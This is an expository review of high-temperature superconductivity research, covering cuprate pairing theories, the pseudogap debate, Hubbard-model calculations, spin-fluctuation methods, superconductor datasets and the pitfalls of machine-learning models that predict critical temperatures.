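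Philip Anderson proposed a different starting point in 1987, the resonating valence bond. In this picture, neighbouring electrons in the insulator pair up with opposite spins, and the pattern of pairs keeps shifting between many arrangements. The pairs can't carry a current because every site is occupied, but doping makes room for them to move. The proposal naturally explains why Tc rises and then falls as doping increases. At low doping, pairing is strong but the superfluid stiffness is low because there are few holes, while at high doping the pairing weakens. The main objection is that undoped cuprates have ordinary antiferromagnetic order instead of Anderson's shifting pattern. Calculations based on the idea also rest on approximations that are hard to test.

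Both of these proposals trace pairing to the magnetic interaction between neighbouring copper atoms. Phonons are another possible source. If oxygen vibrations alone paired the electrons, replacing ordinary oxygen with oxygen-18 should lower the Tc of YBCO by about 5 K, but the measured change is well under 1 K at the doping that gives the highest Tc. But the effect is larger at low doping, and the speed of the electrons changes abruptly at energies close to those of some lattice vibrations. Most physicists think that phonons are too weak to explain the high Tc alone, but they may still raise or lower it.

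### Two readings of the pseudogap

A designer should look for higher stiffness if the pseudogap consists of electron pairs that are not yet phase-coherent, but for ways to suppress the pseudogap if it is a competing state that uses up the same electrons. Two studies published in late 2026 support opposite interpretations, though both used the bismuth cuprate Bi-2212.

*Light-induced Asymmetric Pseudogap below Tc in cuprates* (Armanno, Gingras et al., 2025, later published in *Nature Physics*) describes an experiment that disrupted superconductivity with a brief infrared laser pulse. A second pulse knocked electrons out of the crystal, and the electrons' energies showed which states were available. The superconducting gap is symmetric, with equal numbers of states just above and just below the Fermi energy, while the pseudogap is asymmetric.

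After a weak pulse, the gap partly filled in but stayed symmetric. After a pulse about twice as strong, it became asymmetric for one to two trillionths of a second and was symmetric again by 3.5 trillionths. Heating does not explain the difference, because when Armanno and colleagues compared the two cases at the same electron temperature, 78 K, only the strong pulse had produced the asymmetry. The material's Tc is 91 K, so the pseudogap had reappeared at a temperature where superconductivity normally hides it. They conclude that the pseudogap and superconductivity compete.

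The light-induced gap doesn't exactly match the ordinary pseudogap. It was deepest at the Fermi energy, whereas the pseudogap at 130 K is deepest about 0.02 eV above it. Armanno and colleagues could reproduce the light-induced gap only with a model that combined the pseudogap with remaining superconductivity. Simons Foundation's *Quantum Tug-of-War Limits Higher-Temperature Superconductivity* (2026) presents the competition between the pseudogap and superconductivity as a reason higher temperatures have been so hard to reach. But the experiment covered only one doping and doesn't show how much Tc would rise without the pseudogap.

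*Equivalence of pseudogap and pairing energy in a cuprate high-temperature superconductor* (Niu, Ortego Larrazabal and colleagues, 2024) measured tiny fluctuations in the current between a sharp metal tip and a cuprate crystal. The current is noisier when electrons arrive in pairs than when they arrive one at a time. The energy at which the extra noise began matched the pseudogap energy, and the two rose and fell together from place to place on the crystal. A magnetic field reduced the extra noise, as expected if pairs caused it. The paper appeared in *Science* in November 2026.

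In some places the pairing energy exceeded 0.07 eV. As with Hg-1223, the basic BCS formula gives far too high a Tc, about 460 K when the actual value is at most 91 K. Niu and colleagues conclude that Tc is limited by the pairs' failure to stay in phase. But they measured only at 4.2 K and below, so they did not show that pairs exist above Tc. *Electron pairing in the pseudogap state revealed by shot noise* (2020) reported signs of pairs above Tc in junctions made from a lanthanum cuprate.

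The two results may be compatible. Niu and colleagues rule out a pseudogap unrelated to pairing, but they allow one that involves both pairing and another kind of order. Armanno and colleagues suggest that the competition begins only when superconductivity extends over long distances. No experiment has yet shown which effect limits Tc more.

Even the crystal structure can be uncertain. In *Giant Domain Walls and Intrinsic Heterogeneity in 214 Cuprate Superconductors*, Ladbrook, Wright and Senn (2025) used X-rays to map the interior of a lanthanum cuprate that also contains europium and strontium. At room temperature, its copper-oxygen units should all tilt in the pattern associated with superconductivity. They found walls about 150 nanometres thick where the tilt resembled a second pattern, associated with stripes. At 100 K the second pattern dominated, with fine bands of the first running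 through it.

Cooper pairs and stripes in cuprates extend over only 2 to 15 nanometres, so a wall 150 nanometres thick is effectively a separate material at that scale. Theories that assume one uniform structure may therefore be averaging over two. Ladbrook and colleagues measured neither superconductivity nor stripes, and they leave the connection open. The headline of SciTechDaily's *40 Years of Superconductor Science Just Got Turned Upside Down* (2026) goes much further, and the article describes the walls as hundreds of times wider than expected. But Ladbrook and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 10 nanometres to a few tens of nanometres for a related cuprate.

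### The Hubbard model

Many theorists set aside the details of the crystal and study the Hubbard model, a square grid of sites that stand for the copper atoms. It has two parameters. An electron can hop to a neighbouring site, with a strength t, and two electrons on the same site cost an energy U:

H = −t Σ (c†ᵢσ cⱼσ + c†ⱼσ cᵢσ) + U Σ nᵢ↑ nᵢ↓

The first sum runs over neighbouring sites i and j and both spin directions σ, and c†ᵢσ cⱼσ moves an electron from j to i. In the second sum, nᵢ↑ and nᵢ↓ count the electrons of each spin on site i, so their product is 1 only if the site holds one of each. For cuprates, t is about 0.4 eV and U is usually taken as about 8t. Many studies add a weaker diagonal hop, t′, which is negative in hole-doped cuprates.

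Antiferromagnetism follows from these rules. Two neighbouring electrons with opposite spins can briefly share a site, which lowers their energy by roughly 4t²/U. Electrons with the same spin can't share a site, so they don't get this reduction. Whether the model also superconducts is much harder to work out.

Each site can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold one of each, so N sites have 4ᴺ possible arrangements. Sixteen sites have about 4 billion, and a 16-by-16 grid has about 10¹⁵⁴. The exact wave function includes a number for nearly every arrangement with the right electron count, so exact solutions are limited to roughly 20 sites.

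Monte Carlo methods sample the arrangements at random instead of listing them. This works well when every arrangement has a positive weight that can be used as a probability. But exchanging two electrons flips the sign of the wave function, so some weights are negative, and the answer becomes a small difference between two large sums. The computing time then grows exponentially as the number of electrons rises or the temperature falls. This sign problem disappears when there is exactly one electron per site and no diagonal hopping, but the system is then an insulator rather than a superconductor.

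Theorists therefore use approximations, and different approximations have given different answers. Much of the recent work deals with U = 8t and a doping of one hole per eight sites:

| Work | No diagonal hopping (t′ = 0) | With diagonal hopping |
|---|---|---|
| Combined methods, 2020 and 2024 | stripes, no superconductivity | stripes with superconductivity (t′ = −0.2t) |
| Roth and colleagues, 2025 | stripes, no superconductivity | stripes with superconductivity (t′ = −0.3t) |
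| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | stripes, no superconductivity | stripes with weak or no superconductivity (t′ = −0.2t) |

In *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states*, Roth, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to represent the wave function. They found that the type of stripe changes at a diagonal hopping of about t′ = −0.1t, beyond which superconductivity and stripes coexist. With weaker repulsion (U = 4t) and one hole per six sites, they found d-wave superconductivity without any diagonal hopping.

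A year later, *Extreme competition between stripes and superconductivity in the hole-doped Hubbard model* (Chen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of neural wave function on grids of up to 1,024 sites. The calculations reached lower energies than any before them, which in this kind of method means they are closer to the true ground state. With diagonal hopping, the superconductivity that Ao Chen had earlier found with Roth and colleagues became weak or vanished.

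The differences in energy are tiny. Without diagonal hopping, a superconducting state was 0.0003t per site lower than the stripes on a 16 by 16 grid, but the stripes were 0.0006t lower on a 32 by 32 grid. With t = 0.4 eV, the second difference is equivalent to about 3 K. Even the best energy on the smaller grid was about 0.0014t above an estimate of the exact value, and that estimate is uncertain by the same amount. *Coexisting magnetic, charge, and superconducting orders in the two-dimensional Hubbard model* (2026) finds a similar near-tie at U = 4t, where superconductivity with stripes is only 0.0002t lower in energy than superconductivity alone.

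Each kind of wave function also tends to bias the result toward a particular answer. Those built from electron pairs favour superconductivity, and training did not remove this bias. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking any result with several kinds of wave function.

An exact solution of the model would still not settle which state has the lowest energy in a real cuprate, because the model leaves out the oxygen atoms, the phonons and the repulsion between electrons on different sites. Any of these could shift energies by more than 0.001t, enough to change which state is lowest.

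### Explaining known materials and ranking unknown ones

A theory can explain the cuprates without predicting a better superconductor. Theorists explain trends by comparing similar materials with known structures, so many of the errors in their calculations cancel. To rank unknown materials, they need errors smaller than the differences between candidates, and they must also know that no magnetic or striped state will form instead of superconductivity.

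Cui and colleagues have come closer to this than most. They started from the full crystal structure instead of the Hubbard model, with hundreds of orbitals rather than one per copper atom. They treated a block with four copper atoms in detail, represented the rest of the crystal more simply, and adjusted the two parts until they agreed. The calculation produced d-wave pairing. For the simple cuprate CaCuO₂, they calculated that squeezing the planes raises Tc by 4 to 5 K per gigapascal, compared with a measured 4 to 6 K in cuprates. They also reproduced how pairing varies with the number of planes. Their calculation contains no phonons, so phonons aren't needed to explain either trend.

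The absolute values are less accurate. Cui and colleagues estimate a Tc of about 180 K for CaCuO₂ at ambient pressure, while a doped relative of it superconducts at about 110 K. This 70 K gap is almost twice the difference in Tc between the mercury cuprates with one and three planes. In the calculation, superconductivity also appears at much higher doping than in experiments. The calculation uses a block of four copper atoms, which is too small to contain a stripe, so it excludes the state that competes most closely with superconductivity.

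The two quantities that best track pairing in these calculations may be the most useful result in the search for new superconductors. They are the strength of the magnetic interaction between copper atoms and how fully copper and oxygen share electrons. Both take less work to compute than the pairing itself, so they could help rank new cuprates. There is no evidence yet that they would work for other families of superconductors.

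*Superconductivity studied by solving ab initio low-energy effective Hamiltonians* (2023) derives a simplified model for each of four cuprate families from first principles, with no adjustable parameters, and solves it. These materials were already known to superconduct, so this too tests whether the method can explain known superconductors rather than predict new ones.

### How a spin-fluctuation calculation works

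Calculations like these take too much computation to run on thousands of candidates. A simpler method is to assume that spin fluctuations bind electrons into pairs and calculate the consequences.

It starts with DFT bands, which theorists reduce to a small model containing only the orbitals that matter near the Fermi energy. They then compute the bare susceptibility, which measures how readily the electrons would form a magnetic pattern with wave vector q. The wave vector gives the pattern's direction and spacing. For a single band,

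χ₀(q) = Σₖ [f(εₖ) − f(εₖ₊q)] / (εₖ₊q − εₖ)

Here εₖ is the energy of an electron with momentum k, and f is the probability that the state is occupied. The repulsion U amplifies this response. In the standard approximation,

χ(q) = χ₀(q) / [1 − Uχ₀(q)]

If Uχ₀ reaches 1, the response becomes infinite and the material turns magnetic. Just below that point, a small error in U or χ₀ causes a large error in the calculated response. The amplification is tenfold at Uχ₀ = 0.90 and twentyfold at 0.95, so raising U by less than 6% doubles the amplification.

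The amplified response gives the force between two electrons, V(q), which is roughly 1.5 U²χ(q) for pairs with opposite spins. The last step is the linearised gap equation:

λ₁Δ(k) = −Σₖ′ V(k − k′) F(k′) Δ(k′)

Δ(k) is the gap at momentum k, and F is a positive weight that is largest near the Fermi energy. The pairing eigenvalue λ₁, which is different from the electron-phonon coupling λ, grows as the material cools. The material becomes superconducting when λ₁ reaches 1.

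V is positive because the force is repulsive. Because of the minus sign, λ₁ can be large only if Δ has opposite signs at momenta that V connects strongly. In the cuprates, V peaks at the wave vector of the antiferromagnetic pattern, which connects momenta along the two bond directions. The gap therefore has opposite signs along those directions, a form called d-wave. In the iron compounds, the wave vector connects separate groups of electrons, so the gap keeps one sign within each group but changes sign between them, a form called s±.

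The symmetry of the gap depends mainly on where V peaks, so the method often gets it right. Knowing the symmetry is useful because a d-wave gap makes it harder for current to cross grain boundaries. But λ₁ depends steeply on U, which nobody knows precisely, so the temperature at which λ₁ reaches 1 is not a reliable estimate of Tc. The method is better suited to comparing the pairing strength of similar materials.

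Inácio (2026), in *Generating is not discovering*, automated these steps and tested them on six known superconductors. Reinaldo Inácio is the sole author and works at BITA, a small company in São Paulo. Inácio wrote down the expected answers before running the calculations:

| Material | Accepted pairing | Calculated result |
|---|---|---|
| Niobium | phonons | no preferred magnetic wave vector |
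| Niobium-tin | phonons | no preferred magnetic wave vector |
| MgB₂ | phonons | almost no magnetic pairing (λ₁ = 0.009) |
| BaFe₂As₂ (iron-based) | s± | s± (λ₁ = 0.096) |
| Lanthanum strontium cuprate | d-wave | d-wave |
| YBCO | d-wave | d-wave, but V peaks at an unexpected wave vector |

All six match, but Inácio corrected the models of the lanthanum cuprate and MgB₂ after seeing the first results, and describes the score as calibration rather than a blind test. A blind test on iron selenide was planned, with the expected answer already recorded. Running the computation for a typical small crystal costs 5 to 8 dollars, which is cheap enough to screen many candidates.

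The negative control was SrRu₂As₂, which has the same arrangement of atoms as the iron compound but shows no superconductivity above 1.8 K. Inácio planned two runs and required both to show much weaker pairing than in the iron compound. In the first, Inácio set U to 95% of the value at which each material would become magnetic. The control failed because λ₁ was 0.110 for the ruthenium compound, higher than the iron compound's 0.096. In the second, Inácio scaled U from the iron value according to the width of the electronic bands, and the ruthenium compound's λ₁ fell to 0.0007 or less.

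Inácio counts the second run as the right one and admits to making that choice after seeing the results. The choice is physically reasonable, since the first run needed a U of 3.96 eV for ruthenium compared with 0.92 eV for iron. But one assumption about U changed λ₁ by a factor of more than 100 and determined whether a non-superconductor looked promising. The two models also use different sets of orbitals, so the same value of U is not quite equivalent in both.

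Inácio also tried to use the method for design, testing whether squeezing a nickelate sideways by 1.5% could replace the high pressure it needs to superconduct. The calculated λ₁ fell from 0.027 to 0.017 and the control runs disagreed, so Inácio recorded the result as indeterminate and dropped the candidate. Yet strained nickelate films do superconduct at ambient pressure. These films differ from the crystal in the calculation, but a search that relied on this λ₁ would probably have missed them.

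## What data can a model learn from, and what is missing?

Nobody can reliably calculate the Tc of an unconventional superconductor, so a model that predicts it has to learn from measurements. For conventional superconductors, a model can also learn from calculated values. The two kinds of data cover different materials and have different faults.

### Measured data

Most models trained on measurements use SuperCon, a database maintained by Japan's National Institute for Materials Science. *3DSC* (Sommer, Willa and colleagues, 2022) reports that it contains about 33,000 tested materials, about 10,000 of them duplicates with the same formula. A typical entry gives a chemical formula and a Tc. Few entries mention the crystal's symmetry, and none gives the full crystal structure. The database was offline in December 2021, so many groups worked from a copy of 16,400 materials that another team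 had cleaned and posted. The institute has since released a 2024 version.

Sommer and colleagues cleaned the copy further, which left 15,758 materials, including 3,854 that do not superconduct. They then built 3DSC to add the missing crystal structures. Their program looks up each formula in either the Materials Project, which has about 139,000 structures computed with DFT, or the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which has about 243,000 structures, most of them measured. Many superconductors are doped and have no exact match, so the program can use the structure of a similar compound. For a lanthanum cuprate with 2.5% of its lanthanum replaced by neodymium, it takes the structure of the pure compound and assigns 2.5% of each lanthanum site to neodymium. It does this only if the formulas are similar and the new element's site is clear. This step roughly tripled the number of matches.

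The result is two datasets, one for each collection. The counts below include non-superconductors, and most conventional superconductors fall under "everything else".

| Group | With ICSD structures | Share | With Materials Project structures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuprates | 3,189 | 35% | 874 | 15% |
| Iron-based | 936 | 10% | 517 | 9% |
| Heavy-fermion | 402 | 4% | 418 | 7% |
| Other oxides | 384 | 4% | 310 | 5% |
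| Chevrel phases (molybdenum sulfides and relatives) | 103 | 1% | 74 | 1% |
| Carbon-based | 46 | 0.5% | 30 | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 4,068 | 45% | 3,525 | 61% |

Only the Materials Project version is free to download in full, because the ICSD's licence forbids republishing its structures. The free version has about a quarter as many cuprates as the ICSD version.

Measured critical temperatures cluster by class of superconductor. *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery* (Itani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports three peaks in a larger collection: a strong one below 20 K from conventional superconductors, a small one at 30 to 40 K from the iron compounds, and another at 90 to 100 K from the cuprates.

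### Computed data

The other kind of data comes from running the phonon calculation on thousands of crystals. In *Sampling the Whole Materials Space for Conventional Superconducting Materials*, Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques (2023) did this for 6,912 dynamically stable materials at ambient pressure. An earlier dataset by Kamal Choudhary and Kevin Garrity covered only 1,058 compounds, and Cerqueira and colleagues consider its sampling of the vibrations far too coarse.

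| Calculated Tc | Materials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 K | 2,239 | 32% |
| Above 5 K | 678 | 10% |
| Above 10 K | 214 | 3% |
| Above 40 K | 2 | 0.03% |

Even the few high values are doubtful. Cerqueira and colleagues say most of the outliers are false positives, in which a vibration is so soft that the crystal is nearly unstable.

Later projects built on this work. In *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*, Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model on 7,183 materials with calculated properties. When they set a target Tc of 110 K, far above anything in that set, the model still generated low-Tc structures. Gao and colleagues produced a larger set of the same kind, with calculations for more than 20,000 metals.

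Computed data have the clear advantage of including failures. About two-thirds of the materials in Cerqueira's dataset have a calculated Tc of 1 K or less. The same method also produced every value, whereas measured values come from hundreds of laboratories.

But the method treats every material as a conventional superconductor, so these sets contain no information about unconventional pairing. Cerqueira and colleagues also left out magnetic materials and, for most of the set, crystals with more than eight atoms in the repeating unit. Hg-1223 has sixteen, so it would have been excluded for its size alone. The calculation also ignores spin fluctuations, which can weaken conventional superconductivity, so the calculated share of chromium compounds with a Tc above 5 K, 30%, is probably too high.

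The calculated values also depend on the settings. *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* lists several sources of error, including the fineness of the grids, the treatment of large atomic vibrations and the assumed Coulomb term μ*. For one niobium-tantalum-zirconium compound, Prakash and colleagues calculate a critical temperature of 19.6 K with μ* = 0.10 and 13.7 K with μ* = 0.21. A model trained on such values can at best reproduce the calculation, including its errors.

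### How 86,445 entries become 4,253 materials

The reported size of a measured dataset can be misleading. In *Machine learning reveals common features of unconventional superconductors with high transition temperatures*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for features that cuprates and iron-based superconductors share. They started from SuperCon entries that the 3DSC procedure had matched to ICSD structures.

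| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Match formulas to crystal structures | 86,445 entries |
| Remove materials with a Tc of zero | 65,893 entries |
| Count each formula once | 6,711 compositions |
| Keep formulas whose matched structures agree | 4,253 materials |

The biggest drop comes from counting each formula once, because the average formula had almost ten matched structures. Many of these are repeat measurements of the same crystal, but others are different arrangements of the same elements. A single SuperCon entry can match structures with up to nine different symmetries, and the entry doesn't show which of them superconducts. Xu and colleagues compared the matched structures for each formula, partly by estimating properties such as stiffness with neural networks. They dropped formulas whose structures differed too much, which removed 37% of the compositions.

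*Electron-affinity difference distributions as an organizing principle for superconductivity* (Lesser, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filtered 3DSC with a different measure of similarity and kept 4,325 materials. Each group chose its own cut-offs, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, a few thousand materials is a realistic size for a measured dataset with usable structures.

### What the records leave out

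Researchers seldom publish failed searches, so verified non-superconductors are scarce. Lesser and colleagues count 2.76 superconductors for every tested non-superconductor in the 3DSC dataset, though most materials that chemists test do not superconduct. To fill the gap, model builders often add materials that they assume do not superconduct, or whose other properties suggest that they do not. Itani and colleagues added magnetic compounds from another database and describe these compounds as verified non-superconductors. A model trained on these examples could simply relearn Bernd Matthias's rule to avoid magnetism, which fails for the cuprate and iron-based superconductors.

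Even a recorded failure can be wrong, because a material may superconduct only below the lowest temperature a laboratory's equipment can reach. The quick test that Prakash and colleagues used detects superconductivity only above 4.2 K. If Frank Steglich had stopped cooling at 1.5 K, he would have recorded the first heavy-fermion superconductor as a failure. 3DSC still lists every non-superconductor as having a Tc of 0 K.

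Doping and disorder are hard to represent even when the formula is right. The 3DSC program changes which elements share a site but leaves every atom where it was in the borrowed structure. In a real crystal, a dopant of a different size moves its neighbours. Many neural networks also accept only one element per site, so Xu and colleagues had to modify theirs to use a weighted average of the elements present. They note that compounds in a doping series can be almost indistinguishable to a model even though their critical temperatures differ greatly. The computed sets mostly avoid the problem by including only ordered crystals, but this leaves out doped materials, including most superconducting cuprates.

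The cleaned SuperCon copy also omits pressure, sample preparation and measurement method. Its highest Tc is 143 K, for a mercury cuprate containing lead. That is 10 K above the accepted ambient-pressure record of the time, and the data lack the information needed to determine whether pressure, a lenient definition of Tc or an error explains the difference. Iron selenide has the same formula in bulk and as a single layer on strontium titanate, but the single layer has a far higher Tc. The usual cleaning rule averages repeated measurements and drops a material if the values vary by more than about 5 K. This removes some mistakes, but it also removes materials whose Tc depends on sample preparation.

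Without details of the measurement, superconductivity in an impurity can also be mistaken for superconductivity in the compound being tested. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) reports a superconducting transition in samples of Zr₂VRe₃, a zirconium-vanadium-rhenium compound. The researchers attributed the transition to a trace of another phase and concluded that the compound itself was not a bulk superconductor. A database that records only a formula and a Tc could easily have listed Zr₂VRe₃ as a superconductor.

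Some errors are transcription mistakes. One SuperCon formula for a bismuth cuprate ends in "OY", where Y stands for an unknown amount of oxygen, but software read it as yttrium. Sommer and colleagues removed 128 entries with invalid formulas and four more whose formulas had over 150 atoms, probably because of typing errors. The structure collections have similar problems. In more than 18,000 ICSD entries, the stated composition did not match the one calculated from the structure.

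Near-duplicates are a subtler problem. Sommer and colleagues attribute an unusually large number of entries with a Tc near 90 K to the heavily studied YBCO family, in which each small change in composition counts as a new material. Cuprates also match more crystal structures per formula than low-Tc materials, which gives them extra weight unless the model builder corrects for it. If near-identical compounds are in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recognizing them.

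The ambient-pressure record is 151 K, so there is almost no data at the temperatures that matter most. To identify a room-temperature superconductor, a model trained on the cleaned SuperCon would have to predict a critical temperature twice as high as any in its training data. A model trained on Cerqueira's set, where only two materials exceed 40 K, would have to predict one about seven times as high.

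Better records can fix most gaps in the data, but no dataset can include measured examples of a class of superconductor that nobody has found. 3DSC contains no nickelate superconductors because SuperCon largely predates their discovery, as Lesser and colleagues point out. A database compiled in 1985 would have had no superconducting cuprates, and its highest Tc would have been about 23 K.

### Extracting measurements from papers

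Many of the missing details are in published papers, and language models can now extract them in bulk. Itani and colleagues collected 78,203 records from journals and handbooks, covering 19,058 compositions, about 14,000 of which are not in SuperCon. They mainly cited checks on their earlier database of magnetic materials as evidence that the method is accurate.

A later project, described in *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction* (Manium, Geisler and colleagues, 2026), tested its results more directly. It processed more than 47,000 preprints on superconductivity. The project's program cuts each preprint into overlapping passages of 2,500 characters and keeps those that contain a relevant keyword, a number with a suitable unit and the string "superconduct". It sends these to GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, which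 returns the material, the measured value and conditions such as pressure and sample form. The program then removes implausible values and replaces repeated reports with their median. A second language model transcribed a typewritten survey from 1976 that ordinary text-recognition software could not read.

The resulting database, AutoSuperCon, has 20,354 entries for 6,793 superconductors. A quarter of the entries are for materials under applied pressure. The database covers seven properties besides Tc, including critical fields, the superconducting gap and the critical current density. Each entry includes its source.

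Manium and colleagues compared their Tc values with SuperCon's for the 2,439 superconductors in both databases. Half of the values differed by 0.25 K or less, and half by 3.5% or less. Two of the worst disagreements arose because the language model took a brief effect of a laser pulse for an ordinary Tc in one case and a theoretical value for a measurement in the other. Such mistakes appear to be rare, but the comparison doesn't give a true error rate, since SuperCon has errors of its own and nearly two-thirds of the superconductors in AutoSuperCon have no SuperCon value to check against. The checks on other properties covered only 24 values for critical fields and 19 for the rest.

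Having several properties for the same material let the group test some standard rules. In basic BCS theory, twice the gap divided by Tc is 3.53 when both are in the same energy units. The Pauli limit, the magnetic field at which aligning the electrons' spins should break ordinary Cooper pairs, is 1.86 tesla for each kelvin of Tc.

| Family | Median gap ratio | Upper critical fields above the Pauli limit |
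|---|---|---|
| Cuprates | 6.35 | 24% |
| Heavy-fermion | 5.20 | 59% |
| Iron-based | 4.68 | 66% |
| Others, mostly conventional | 3.64 | 13% |

The group also set a ceiling on Tc, proportional to the superfluid density, so that 97.5% of the 382 materials fell below it. The ceiling fits the idea that low superfluid stiffness can limit Tc, but it doesn't prove a physical limit because the group fitted it to these materials.

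AutoSuperCon fills the gaps in data on pressure and sample form better than the gaps in data on doping and on materials that failed to superconduct. The program rejects formulas with an unspecified amount of dopant, such as FeSe₁₋ₓSₓ, and it reads only text, so it misses values that appear only in a graph. AutoSuperCon also lists only superconductors, so anyone training a model to recognize non-superconductors must find examples elsewhere.

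### Publishing the failures

The best-known attempt to record failures is Hideo Hosono's project, which ran from 2010 to 2014 with Japanese government funding. Over 40 researchers in four groups looked for new superconductors among more than 1,000 materials. The review by Hosono, Tanabe and colleagues, *Exploration of new superconductors and functional materials* (2015), lists about 700 materials that did not superconduct. They hoped the list would help later searches, and they write that no academic journal had previously presented unsuccessful results in this field.

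The review gives a success rate of about 3%, or some 30 materials, and its abstract mentions "several tens" of new superconductors. Elsewhere in the review the total is more than 100, perhaps because it includes doped versions of the same compound. None reached the project's target of 77 K, and the highest Tc was 56 to 58 K, in iron compounds.

Experienced solid-state chemists chose each candidate, so the 3% is not the chance that a random material superconducts. That selection also makes the failures unusually useful for training. A model can easily learn to separate superconductors from ordinary magnets, but in a real search it would have to rule out candidates much like these 700 materials, which looked promising to experts and still failed. The list is small, though, with less than a fifth of the number of non-superconductors already in the cleaned SuperCon.

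## How do machine-learning models predict a critical temperature?

A model's possible inputs depend largely on the available data. SuperCon mostly lists formulas, so models trained on it predict Tc from the formula alone. The computed datasets include crystal structures, so models trained on them can also use the positions of the atoms. Researchers report the accuracy of both kinds of model with the same few metrics, which are easy to misread.

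### Reading the accuracy figures

To test a model, researchers hold back part of the data, the test set, and compare the model's predictions with the known values. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors in kelvin. The coefficient of determination, R², compares the model with a trivial rule that predicts the test set's average Tc for every material:

R² = 1 − Σ(true Tc − predicted Tc)² / Σ(true Tc − average Tc)²

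R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model no better than the trivial rule, and negative for a worse one. Both R² and the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error, give large errors much more weight because they square each error.

The two measures can disagree badly because most materials in the computed data barely superconduct. *Towards Experimentally Realizable Superconductors with Disorder-Aware Guided Diffusion* (Valentini, Di Gianluca and colleagues, 2026) used 7,183 metals with a median Tc of 0.96 K. Suppose a test set has 90 materials with a Tc of 1 K, nine with 10 K and one with 40 K. Model A predicts 1 K for every material, and Model B overestimates every Tc by 2 K.

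| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the 40 K material | 1 K | 42 K |
| MAE | 1.2 K | 2.0 K |
| R² | −0.07 | 0.81 |

Model A has the lower average error, but it would never find a superconductor worth making.

A model can have a low MAE and still predict poorly. In *Accelerating superconductor discovery through tempered deep learning of the electron-phonon spectral function* (2024), Gibson, Hire and colleagues fitted a simple linear model as a baseline. Its MAE was 2.84 K, about the same as the 2.94 K that Cerqueira and colleagues had reported for a neural network on different data. But its R² was −0.08, so it did worse than guessing the average. Gibson, Hire and colleagues recommend reporting MAE, RMSE and R² together. Another safeguard is to report errors separately for materials with high and low critical temperatures, as *Data-driven Design of High Pressure Hydride Superconductors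 using DFT and Deep Learning* (2023) does above and below 50 K.

### Predicting from the formula

A formula-based model first turns the formula into a fixed list of numbers. For an alloy of rhenium and zirconium, whose thermal conductivities are 48 and 23 watts per metre per kelvin, the list might include their average, 35.5, and their difference, 25. The model does the same for atomic mass, atomic radius and other properties of the elements. It is trained to predict the measured Tc from these numbers.

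Most of these models use decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers, such as whether the average atomic weight is below some value, and ends in a predicted Tc. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects errors from the earlier ones.

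Most later models follow the approach of two early ones but change the algorithm and the data. Stanev, Oses and colleagues (2017), in *Machine learning modeling of superconducting critical temperature*, computed 145 numbers per formula and trained a random forest to classify whether Tc was above 10 K. It was right for about 92% of test materials. A second forest predicted the logarithm of Tc for the materials above 10 K. Hamidieh (2018), in *A Data-Driven Statistical Model for Predicting the Critical Temperature of a Superconductor*, used 81 numbers per formula and gradient boosting. *Predicting new superconductors and their critical temperatures using unsupervised machine learning* (2020) compressed the formulas mathematically before training a variant of the random forest. The newest of these models, from Manium and colleagues in November 2026, uses TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained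 to make predictions from tables.

| Model | Data | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stanev and colleagues | SuperCon, above 10 K only | R² 0.88 for log Tc |
| Hamidieh | 21,263 SuperCon entries | R² 0.92, RMSE 9.5 K |
| *Predicting new superconductors and their critical temperatures using unsupervised machine learning* | about 30,000 SuperCon compounds | R² 0.93, RMSE 8.9 K |
| Manium and colleagues | 5,843 superconductors from AutoSuperCon | R² 0.83 for log Tc, median error 1.6 K |

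The last R² is not directly comparable with the others, because AutoSuperCon merges repeated reports of a material into one value and the test includes materials below 10 K. Even so, newer algorithms have not improved accuracy much in nearly a decade.

A high R² on this kind of data is also less impressive than it looks. In Hamidieh's data, cuprates make up half the entries and have an average Tc of 59.9 K, while the other materials average 9.5 K. Predicting those two averages, using only whether a material is a cuprate, would give an R² of about 0.54. Stanev and colleagues found the same effect when they trained a separate model for each family. R² was about 0.85 for the low-Tc materials, just under 0.8 for the cuprates and 0.74 for the iron compounds, all lower than the 0.88 for the combined model. They call the higher combined figure "a purely geometric effect", since each family mostly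 occupies its own range of Tc.

Repeated entries can inflate the score further. Hamidieh's data has a dozen entries for one barium lanthanum cuprate, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. Their Tc values range from 9.4 to 38 K, which also limits the accuracy of any formula-based model, because it must predict the same Tc for every entry. The best it can do is predict a value near the middle, and Hamidieh's model predicts 24.4 K.

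Hamidieh trained the model only on superconductors, so it predicts a Tc for any formula, even a deliberately nonsensical fluorine-chlorine compound. For two superconductors reported after the data were collected, the model predicted a Tc of 11.5 K and 6.4 K, but the actual values are about 3 K and 1.3 K. Both errors are within the quoted 9.5 K, so a prediction can fall within that margin and still be several times too high for a material with a low Tc.

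A common approach is to first classify whether a material superconducts, then predict a critical temperature (Tc) only for those that pass. *Accelerating the Search for Superconductors Using Machine Learning* (2025) does this with two random forests. Some non-superconductors pass the first step by mistake and are then given a Tc. According to the paper, these materials should superconduct after a change of composition or pressure, but until a measurement confirms this, they count as false positives.

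Accuracy in the first step can be as misleading as MAE. When Stanev and colleagues tested a classifier on about 1,500 materials from the ICSD, it classified 98% of them correctly. But 96.6% of the materials were in the group below 10 K, so a rule that put every material in that group would have been 96.6% accurate. Precision and recall are more useful measures. Of the materials the model flagged as above 10 K, 74% really were (precision), and it flagged 66% of all the materials above 10 K (recall). Applied to the whole ICSD, the method picked out about 2,000 compounds with a predicted Tc above 20 K. The vast majority contained copper and oxygen, so the model had largely learned to recognize possible relatives of the cuprates.

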